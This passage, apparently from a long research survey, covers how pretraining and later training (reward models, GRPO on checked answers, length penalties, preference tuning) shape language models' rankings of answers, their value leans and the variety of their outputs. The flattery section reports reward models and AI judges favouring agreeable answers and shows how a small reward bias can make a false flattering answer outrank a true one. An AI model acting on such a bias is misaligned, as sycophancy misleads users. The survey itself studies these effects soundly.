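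For some other values, word frequency has not been ruled out as an explanation. Christian and colleagues also scored the ten reward models on words for five moral concerns. As answers for the best thing, words for authority and fairness ranked higher in Llama-based models, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in Gemma-based models. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher in both cases, so those three results could reflect a general readiness to use the words.

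Frequency in the training text could still explain this pattern, including the reversal, if Llama's text contains more passages that praise freedom and Gemma's more that praise love. The paper doesn't identify the text responsible, but differences in what each developer collected and filtered seem a likely cause. A lean of this kind would still count as intrinsic, because the question doesn't mention a particular value.

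The finding may not extend as far as the large F suggests. The test's 208 degrees of freedom come from the number of prompts. The 54 questions, two kinds of word and two models give 216 median ranks, and the test subtracts eight averages. The prompts are also close paraphrases, built from three adjectives, three phrases such as "in the world" and three ways of asking for one word. The result is therefore strong evidence that these two pretrained models differ from each other across small changes of wording, but weaker evidence about their model families.

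Many of the 82 nouns are probably also very unlikely to come next after such a question, and pretraining does little to correct the order of unlikely continuations. Christian and colleagues met this problem when they used the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward. The largest log-ratios came from junk tokens that neither model would produce. To correct for this, they multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, (p + q)/2. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.4, the word's score is 0.25 × 1.39, or 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log-ratio, 6.9, but its score is only about 0.000003.

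By this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. At the opposite end of the ranking were a formatting mark for bold text and then "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so the gap may not grow with size in models that have only been pretrained.

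None of the 54 versions of these questions states anyone's identity. A useful follow-up would be to put the same question to a monk, a company founder and a prisoner. If Llama leaned towards agency relative to Gemma in all three cases, the lean would look more like a stable disposition. If the lean appeared only for the unnamed speaker, it would reflect the kind of speaker each model defaults to.

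### How long the lean lasts

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of the two small models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early on, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. The Gemma version came to score agency words such as "choice" more highly, and the Llama version did the same for communion words such as "families".

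In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed the gap further, while the choice between two datasets made little difference. Offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A version based on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between it and Llama remained after the largest run. Another group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group's method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text and may also have preserved its leanings.

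These leanings may persist because most comparisons concern ordinary requests, so training on them is unlikely to change how a model ranks love and freedom. All of these runs began with instruction-tuned models, so they show how durable a starting model's leanings are. The evidence linking those leanings to pretraining comes from the test with the 82 nouns.

Reward models also slightly favour the writing of the model they started from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and had reward models rank them. Reward models based on Tulu, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama, ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models did. The Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models likewise favoured responses from their own families. Differences in quality between the eight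 language models can't explain this, because every reward model judged the same responses.

Some of the favouritism came from the comparisons used in training, which in one dataset included Tulu's own responses, but it remained when Malik and colleagues looked at each dataset separately. They use "base model" to mean the model that a reward model starts from, and most of these had already been trained further after pretraining. The favouritism could therefore be for a style that a model learned during chatbot training.

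Malik and colleagues also trained some reward models directly from pretrained models, and these runs are better evidence of what pretraining contributes. With the same preference data, the reward model trained from pretrained Qwen 7B picked the correct mathematical answer out of four 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.2 per cent for the one from Llama 8B. Pretraining thus affected how well the finished reward models recognise correct answers, but this result concerns mathematical ability and is little evidence of which values either model favours.

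### Moral judgements without labels

A pretrained model may have learned which acts people approve of without showing it in its ordinary answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four pretrained models with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", followed by "I think this Claim is", and compared its choice of "True" or "False" with crowdworkers' judgements.

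With a direct question, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than guessing on 2,024 such claims, even though the prompt encouraged it to behave like an assistant. The 70-billion-parameter version scored about 75 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues then used Internal Coherence Maximization, an existing method that needs no human labels. It works as follows:

1. The program gives random labels to a few claims.
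2. It picks another claim and proposes a label, with the claims labelled so far in the prompt.
3. It corrects contradictions, such as labels which imply both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.
4. It keeps the change if the labels as a whole now score better, and sometimes even if they don't.

The score is the sum of each label's log-probability given all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions. Labels therefore score highly when the pretrained model can easily predict them from each other. If the model has learned a concept such as "acts that people disapprove of", labels that follow this concept should score well.

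All four models scored at least 81 per cent with this method, more than the chatbot versions scored with direct questions or with many labelled examples in the prompt. On everyday moral cases from a second collection, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65 to 86 per cent and Mistral 7B from 67 to 96. The same two models reached only 60 per cent on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

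These results show that the models' probabilities contain much information about one quality ranking, people's moral judgements. The ranking of "True" and "False" after a single claim reflected those judgements poorly, and the search recovered them better by considering many claims together. Alizadeh and colleagues call this an intrinsic capacity for moral reasoning, but a model could get these scores just by recognising what people condemn, which it needs to do to write convincing villains as well as saints. We cannot tell from the labels or their accuracy whether the model is disposed to bring about the approved act.

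A third test shows the difference between describing a norm and endorsing it. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to form statements such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted a failure to affirm one as an error. Pretrained models made errors in 12.0 per cent of cases, chatbots in 9.9, and the label search in 4.1. All made fewer errors when the statement said that people "should have" the right. Some of the original "errors" may have been descriptions of the world, since many people are denied these rights.

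### Choices that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a bolder claim, that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing x over y. Then they tested how well a single scale of utility could account for all the choices:

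P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is its spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted such a scale better and chose more decisively. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If every choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns do. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had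 held back, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic.

This is good evidence that models make regular choices, but it is little evidence about pretraining. *Utility Engineering* reports trends across model size and general ability, without separating pretrained models from those with later training. Mazeika and colleagues describe the most troubling values as those of "LLM assistants", so these values, at least, may not be intrinsic.

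Coherence alone would also not be enough to tell whether a model has a goal or is reproducing a regularity in its training text. A model that copies writers who mostly agree will choose coherently, but if the writers are more divided, its choices may form cycles. For example, suppose equal numbers of writers rank three outcomes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each writer is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Training a model to write as a single assistant character could remove such cycles. A rise in coherence might then reflect a more definite character, although this wouldn't explain why coherence increases with model size.

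### Wording and option order

Mazeika and colleagues present the options in both orders because models often favour a position. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50 per cent, as if the model were indifferent. Smaller models could therefore look less coherent partly because position affects them more. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no position bias. Two models can't establish that position bias explains the trend with size, but this is easy to check.

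One way to test for a stable preference is to present the same two options in both orders and count how often the model picks the same outcome. A model that chooses at random would do so half the time, and one that always picks the first option never would, although both would pick each outcome 50 per cent of the time on average. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses this measure to test 30 models, and also varies the option labels, the size of the rewards and the scenario. The paper treats any sensitivity to format as a sign that surface cues drive the choice. That seems too strict, since a model could have a weak preference that position sometimes outweighs. Still, a preference that appears only after averaging over both orders is weaker evidence of a stable disposition than one that holds in each order.

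Small changes in phrasing can also alter answers, so *Style over Story* (2025), which measures models' preferences about fiction, uses several kinds of instruction and shuffles its 200 options between runs. These precautions address accidental features of a prompt, but they don't remove the speaker it implies. When *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose as a student who wants the most budget-friendly option, price alone predicted every choice, a regularity that came from the character in the prompt.

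A goal-directed preference should also affect what a model does when it isn't answering a question about its preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted scales in experiments on behaviour, and its subtitle calls the outcome a "utility-behavior gap".

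## How training for correctness, effort and tone changes the ranking

Researchers can find out what one criterion adds to a pretrained model's ranking by training the model for that criterion and comparing its behaviour before and after, with the same prompts and number of attempts. Few comparisons fully meet these conditions, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

### Labelling text during pretraining

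Developers can introduce a criterion during pretraining. In conditional pretraining, a program scores each passage of the training text and puts a label in front of it, such as "good" or "bad". The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, with the label as part of the preceding text. To get text that meets the criterion, a user starts the prompt with "good". Korbak and colleagues tested this method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), and their models produced much less offensive text after the "good" label than ordinary pretrained models did.

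In the email example, suppose that the program looks for useful criticism. It labels as good 10 per cent of the emails that continue with A ("it looks good to me"), 50 per cent of those with B ("I have a few comments") and 90 per cent of those with C ("the totals do not add up"). A model that copies the labelled text perfectly has these probabilities:

| | All emails together | After "good" | After "bad" |
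|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The "good" column shows the probabilities a model would learn if a filter had removed every email with the other label. Labelling keeps those emails, so the model still learns from them and can tell the two kinds apart. Its overall ranking stays the same, because the two labelled columns average out to the original probabilities. The model has learned which emails the scoring program rates highly, but it puts C first only when the prompt includes the "good" label, so that order is not intrinsic, even though the model learned it in pretraining.

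### Rewarding answers that pass a check

When an automatic check supplies the reward, usually in mathematics or programming, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem whose answer is on record. Each solution contains some reasoning and ends with a final answer in a fixed format.
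2. A program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs a set of tests instead.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the solution's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

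If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that the method gives no direct credit to individual steps, because every token in a solution gets the same advantage. A lucky guess after bad reasoning therefore gets the same advantage as a sound proof.

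If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often with the hardest problems, where a new approach would help most. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a correct solution. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that this training could in principle discover new solutions, but can reinforce only what the model happens to produce.

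### One attempt and many attempts

Training for correctness clearly makes models more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the pretrained model could not. The usual test gives the pretrained model and the trained one many attempts at each problem, and counts a problem as solved by a model if any of its attempts is right.

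In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that it doesn't. In mathematics, they compared pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions whose only further training was reinforcement learning. Both versions got the same prompts, sampling temperature and length limit. The prompts contained no worked examples, which probably put the pretrained models at a disadvantage, since they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them on every test.

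A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem may sometimes guess the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. The pretrained model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning, so guessing explains little of its success on those problems.

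Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves in many attempts, if it helps with some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one of them half of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 10 to 25 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only one.

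Other researchers have found smaller or opposite changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a model across thirteen training checkpoints. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with training assisted by a stronger model. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points.

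| Study and training | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva mathematics test | higher | about −9 (128 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why* | +2.1 | lower (64 attempts) |
| Bangera and Gupta | +3.3 | +2.4 (256 attempts) |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary training | usually higher | −0.5 (256 attempts) |
| Cai and colleagues, with a teacher | higher | +9.8 (256 attempts) |

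Cai and colleagues present their result as evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities. In each of three rounds, they picked twenty problems that the model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then rewarded correct answers as usual. The comparison model had ordinary training without these solutions, so the gain may come largely from the teacher. That would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that models learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's solutions. At least three of the five starting models had already been trained further after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about pretrained models in particular.

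Averages can hide changes in both directions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO training a model no longer solved 6.3 per cent of the problems that its base version could solve, but newly solved 5.4 per cent. Some of this turnover is probably chance. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a run of 256 attempts will include a success only 63 per cent of the time, and two such runs will give different results 46 per cent of the time. Comparing two runs of the pretrained model would show how much turnover to expect from chance alone.

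### Whether the solutions were already there

A language model gives every possible solution some probability, because the softmax never gives a token exactly zero, so in that sense no solution is ever new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that even tokens picked at random would produce the right reasoning after an astronomical number of attempts. They claim that correct solutions turn up within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. A solution with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear in 128 attempts only about 1 per cent of the time, so if training made it common, it would seem new.

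Under the tilting formula, perfect training would raise the probability of every right solution relative to every wrong one by the same factor. At β = 0.2 that factor is 148, which turns a success rate of 1 per cent into 60 per cent. The order within each group would stay the same.

The formula also implies that the success rate should rise on every problem, so a perfectly trained model would do better with any number of attempts. When a trained model solves fewer problems than its pretrained version, the reward itself cannot be the cause. More likely, training reinforced the few right solutions that the model happened to produce, and habits that worked on easier problems replaced the rarer approaches that harder ones needed. *Flat-RLVR* reports that a modified training algorithm reduces the narrowing, which also suggests that rewarding correctness doesn't have to cause it.

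*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows how far such habits can spread. The study compared how the pretrained Qwen3-4B and a version trained with GRPO answered problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Across sixteen responses to a problem, the pretrained model used an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model used 3.2. The trained model consistently began by saying that it had a problem to solve. That sentence seems unlikely to make an answer more accurate. It probably spread because it happened to begin correct solutions, and GRPO gives every token in a correct solution the same credit.

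The same study tested whether training does more than exaggerate the pretrained model's own ranking. It sharpened the pretrained model's probabilities, as Karan and Du did, and found that this did not consistently recover the gain on AIME. This makes sense if some right solutions start out less probable than wrong ones. Sharpening would widen that gap, but a reward for right answers can reverse the order.

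Bangera and Gupta looked for signs that training had given the model new knowledge. They planted errors in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal representations. At all thirteen checkpoints, the probes scored a flawed example above a sound one 80 to 84 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Training the model had therefore not made its representation of mistakes noticeably clearer, although its representation at the final answer did change. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the pretrained model already had the knowledge. It solved 94.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, which supports their conclusion for most problems but doesn't settle the question for the few that only the trained model solved.

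Current evidence suggests that ordinary training on answers checked against a key mostly raises the ranking of correct solutions to which the pretrained model already gave an appreciable probability.

### Rewards and penalties for length

Effort here means the work a continuation shows or requires, such as its length or its number of reasoning steps or tokens. Pretraining doesn't reward effort, and a pretrained model even assigns higher full probabilities to short text. Later training can raise or lower the ranking of continuations that show or require more effort.

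Reward models often push towards longer text. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether this happens even when the extra words add little. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to make it longer, then rewrite the result to make it shorter again. They compared these two versions so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs by majority vote. People favoured the longer version 33.7 per cent of the time, while four reward models favoured it 60.1 per cent of the time on average.

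The rewriting didn't always change only the length. One printed example is about the benefits of regular exercise for the heart, muscles and stress. The short version has ten words. The long version has 41, but it also replaces stronger muscles with "muscular fortification" and mentions cortisol. People who rejected it may have disliked the vocabulary as much as the length.

The result can be consistent with Chen and colleagues' observation that the preferred response in ordinary preference data is usually longer. A longer response in that data often contains more information, whereas the rewritten one was supposed to say the same thing at greater length. A reward model that learned to use length as a sign of quality would do well on the ordinary pairs and badly on the rewritten ones.

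It is less clear whether these reward models learned to favor length from their training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found roughly the same correlation between length and people's choices as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. The preference for length may therefore come from something else, such as the language models the reward models were built from.

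Developers who want brief answers can subtract a small amount per token from the reward. If this penalty is too large, training can favour a short wrong answer over a long right one. Suppose the reward before the penalty is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. A right solution of 1,300 tokens then scores −0.3, while a wrong guess of 200 tokens scores −0.2, so training would favour the guess. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the right solution scores 0.87 and the guess −0.02.

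With GRPO, however, even a very small length penalty can have a strong effect. On problems that the model always solves, length becomes the only thing that training rewards. Suppose all four solutions in a group are correct and have 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. Without a penalty, their advantages would all be zero. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty ten times smaller gives practically the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also ten times smaller.

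The same thing happens when all four solutions are wrong. The shortest one gets the highest advantage, so the model learns to make short attempts at problems it cannot yet solve, even though those problems may need long ones. Developers can avoid this by penalizing length only when the answer is right. A group of wrong answers then has no effect on the model, as before, but training still pushes the model towards shorter right answers.

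A model trained this way would learn to rank short solutions above long ones, while a model tuned on the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested would tend to rank long ones higher, even if both started with the same pretrained ranking.

### Flattery, jargon and other matters of tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues built similar pairs for four other features: list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and flattery (excessive agreement with the user). For flattery, they used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The table shows how often the version with more of the feature won, and how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of people about a pair.

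| Feature | Reward models chose it (%) | People chose it (%) | Reward models and people disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 | over 50 |
| Vagueness | about 61 | much less often | over 50 |
| Flattery | somewhat less often than people | about 50 | 40.6 |
| List formatting | 89.5 | about as often | 12.6 |

Across all five features, including length, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. For flattery, they chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, yet still disagreed with them on two pairs in five. A reward model can therefore favour flattery about as often as people do, but in the wrong cases. Part of the disagreement is noise, because each human majority comes from only three people. For vagueness, those three were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

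A reward model can learn to reward the wrong feature even when people's choices are reasonable, as with jargon. In the sample of training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4 per cent of the time. But when the responses differed only in jargon, they chose the one with jargon 20.9 per cent of the time. Technical terms in ordinary data probably come with expert knowledge, which people do like, and the reward models seem to have learned to reward the terms themselves.

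When used as judges, the chatbots Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Developers often use such models in place of human raters, so this preference for flattery can influence the next model's training.

A small bias in the reward can change a ranking considerably. If a reward model scores an agreeable answer 0.2 points above a plain one, perfect tuning with β = 0.1 multiplies the agreeable answer's probability relative to the plain one by about 7.4. Suppose the plain answer is true, the agreeable one is false, and the starting model makes the true answer three times as probable as the false one. After tuning, the false answer would be about two and a half times as probable as the true one. Giving correctness enough weight in the reward would prevent this, but only if the reward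 model can detect the error.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model on the new pairs to prefer the originally preferred response to the altered one. With 500 to 1,000 added examples per feature, the model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and its scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

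Nearly all of this improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 points. Disagreement also fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, but these changes could easily be chance given the small number of pairs. Some worsening for lists and flattery would be unsurprising, because the reward models already favoured them no more than people did, and training on the new pairs made the models favour them even less.

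These experiments measure the preferences of reward models and judges. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) examines the text that language models write, counting em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of machine writing. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words, and the version that Meta trained to follow instructions used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.6, compared with an average of 3.2 in a small sample of published essays. Freeburg attributes the differences between companies to how each one used human feedback. That is plausible, but only the Llama comparison shows a model before and after further training, and it rests on ten short samples and can't isolate the effect of any one stage of Meta's training.

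### How a lean becomes a near-fixed answer

A model should vary its answers to some requests. If a hundred people ask it to toss a fair coin, about half should get heads. Tasks like this make it easy to see how concentrated a model's probabilities have become, because the right proportions are known.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) provides an early comparison. One prompt describes a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and stops just before the colour of the marble drawn. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7 per cent, when 50.2 would be right. For eight open models, Lovering and colleagues could also compare the pretrained and chat versions. The chat versions had lower entropy, by an average of 0.36 to 1.19 bits depending on the task, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss.

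In the marble task, the pretrained models gave the two named colours only 30 to 54 per cent of the probability and the rest to other continuations, so the comparison is rather loose. The task of picking a whole number from a short range gives firmer evidence, because the pretrained models put at least 82 per cent of their probability on valid numbers. This task also showed the largest fall in entropy. The chat versions' answers varied about as much as a choice between two or three equally likely numbers, when the correct number was closer to five. Lovering and colleagues had told the chat versions to follow the numbers in the text, which should have helped them.

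Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models for one answer at a time, 200 times per task, and stated the proportions in which the different answers should appear. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and actual proportions. A model that should choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5 but always gives the same one has an error of 0.80.

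| Model | Even choice from 1 to 5, pretrained | Same task, tuned | Average of five tasks, pretrained | Same tasks, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen model had the largest possible error on the first task. The pretrained models were far from perfect either, and all of them did badly on the two tasks with five unequal options. The tuned Llama did better than the pretrained version on one task, a choice between two options in the ratio 70 to 30.

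The prompts also differed, because the pretrained models were given three worked examples and the tuned models got a plain request in chat format. Jang and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the prompt the same and changed only the weights. They subtracted the pretrained model's weights from the tuned model's, then added varying amounts of the difference to the pretrained weights. For Qwen, the average error was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.29 with half of it, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times the difference. Over the same range, the average probability of the model's most probable answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. A second model, OLMo 2, showed a similar but smaller trend. This is strong evidence that the tuning itself concentrates the probabilities, at least in these two models.

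Not all further training has the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, mostly aimed at programming, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than that of the ordinary pretrained version. In OLMo 2, whose developers have released every stage, the error rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after training on checked answers. Each stage built on the one before, so we can't tell from these figures what any stage would have done alone.

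Preference tuning and a low sampling temperature can make a chatbot give one answer almost every time, even when neither the pretrained model nor the raters strongly favour it. Suppose a pretrained model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and 55 per cent of raters choose the first, perhaps only because it is more familiar. With β = 0.1, perfect preference tuning raises the first answer's probability to 92 per cent. If the chatbot then samples at a temperature of 0.5, the first answer appears 99 per cent of the time.

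Rewarding answers one at a time also pushes a model towards giving its best answer every time. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, so that variety can earn a reward. But rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral model in the table had, according to public descriptions, only been fine-tuned on demonstrations, and its answers became concentrated too.

Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, had offered an explanation that doesn't need rewards. It extends the simulator view from kinds of writer to kinds of world. On this account, fine-tuning on uniformly polite and cautious text acts as evidence for worlds where people write like that. Because developers give this text so much weight, the model also concentrates its probability on fewer worlds, which narrows its range of continuations. Jozdien based the argument on how one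 early model behaved and called it tentative, but the Mistral result fits the explanation.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from twenty models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, and names such as Elara and Elias recurred. The study has no pretrained models for comparison, but it cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the text used for its later training. A model can apparently come to favour a name just because it appears often in the demonstrations.

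Forbidding a model's favourite answer makes it favour another. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the models lists of forbidden names, other names became dominant. Jang and colleagues found the same with numbers. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78 per cent of requests for a random number between 1 and 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent. A special preference for 42 would not explain most of this behaviour.

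Raising the temperature doesn't restore the variety either. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two options in the ratio 70 to 30, the favoured option scored more than 14 nats above the other, making it over a million times as probable. The temperature needed to produce the requested ratio is the gap divided by ln(70/30), or about 17, but the service allows a maximum of 2.

The tuned models still have the information they fail to use. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of answers in the right proportions, or for the proportions themselves, its average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The pretrained Llama could also write such lists fairly accurately, so this ability does not depend on chat training.

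A model's nearly fixed answers can look like firm opinions even when they depend on how the prompt is written. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o survey questions with short descriptions of imaginary respondents, and repeated each combination fifty times. In 57 of 100 combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The researchers then kept the descriptions the same but varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. The answers became more varied, so many of the fixed answers must have depended on the wording or layout of the prompt. Across 100 questions, the average error against real survey results also fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

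## How often human raters agree

Preference tuning moves a model's ranking towards the continuations that people choose. The more often people agree, the clearer this target is. If two careful readers often choose different continuations from the same pair, a model can't consistently match both.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters pick the same continuation. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, measured it for long research reports written by language models. They recruited sixteen people with at least a master's degree to compare 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair answering the same question. Three raters judged each pair and could not call a tie. The agreement rate between two raters was 71.4 per cent, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of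 the pairs.

Luck produces some of this agreement, since raters who tossed a coin would agree half of the time. Kappa corrects for luck by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that would be possible:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

For the reports this gives (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.43. By a common convention, that counts as moderate agreement.

If a share p of people prefer one of two reports, a random pair of people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.714 when p is about 0.83, so an agreement rate of 71 per cent would arise if 83 per cent of people, rather than 71 per cent, preferred the same report in every pair. It would also arise if everyone agreed on 43 per cent of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 57 per cent. Three votes per pair can't distinguish these two situations, because both lead to unanimous votes on 57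 per cent of pairs. With 25 votes per pair, unanimous votes would occur on fewer than 1 per cent of pairs in the first situation and about 43 per cent in the second.

The distinction affects how well a model could do. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these choices. Their best model, which writes a list of criteria for each question, led to the majority's choice in 65.7 per cent of pairs, and they attribute most of the remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. They would be right if all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, where even an ideal model has to guess. But if people split 83 to 17 on every pair, a model that always picks the report most people prefer would match the majority of three raters about 92 per cent of the time, well above their model's 65.7 per cent.

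Early work on preference tuning reported similar agreement rates. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that its researchers agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons between summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the people who supplied training comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, while a separate group did so 77.3 per cent of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who trained an early assistant at Anthropic, found only about 63 per cent agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers.

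In an earlier result, seven pretrained models matched the crowdworkers' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data about 50 to 53 per cent of the time, after a correction for length. If crowdworkers agree with each other about as often as they agreed with Anthropic's researchers, no model could score anywhere near 100 per cent on their individual choices. The best possible score would be between 63 per cent, if all the disagreement came from pairs that split people evenly, and 76 per cent, if every pair split people to the same degree. The pretrained models still did badly, but they fell 10 to 26 points short of the best possible score, rather than almost 50.

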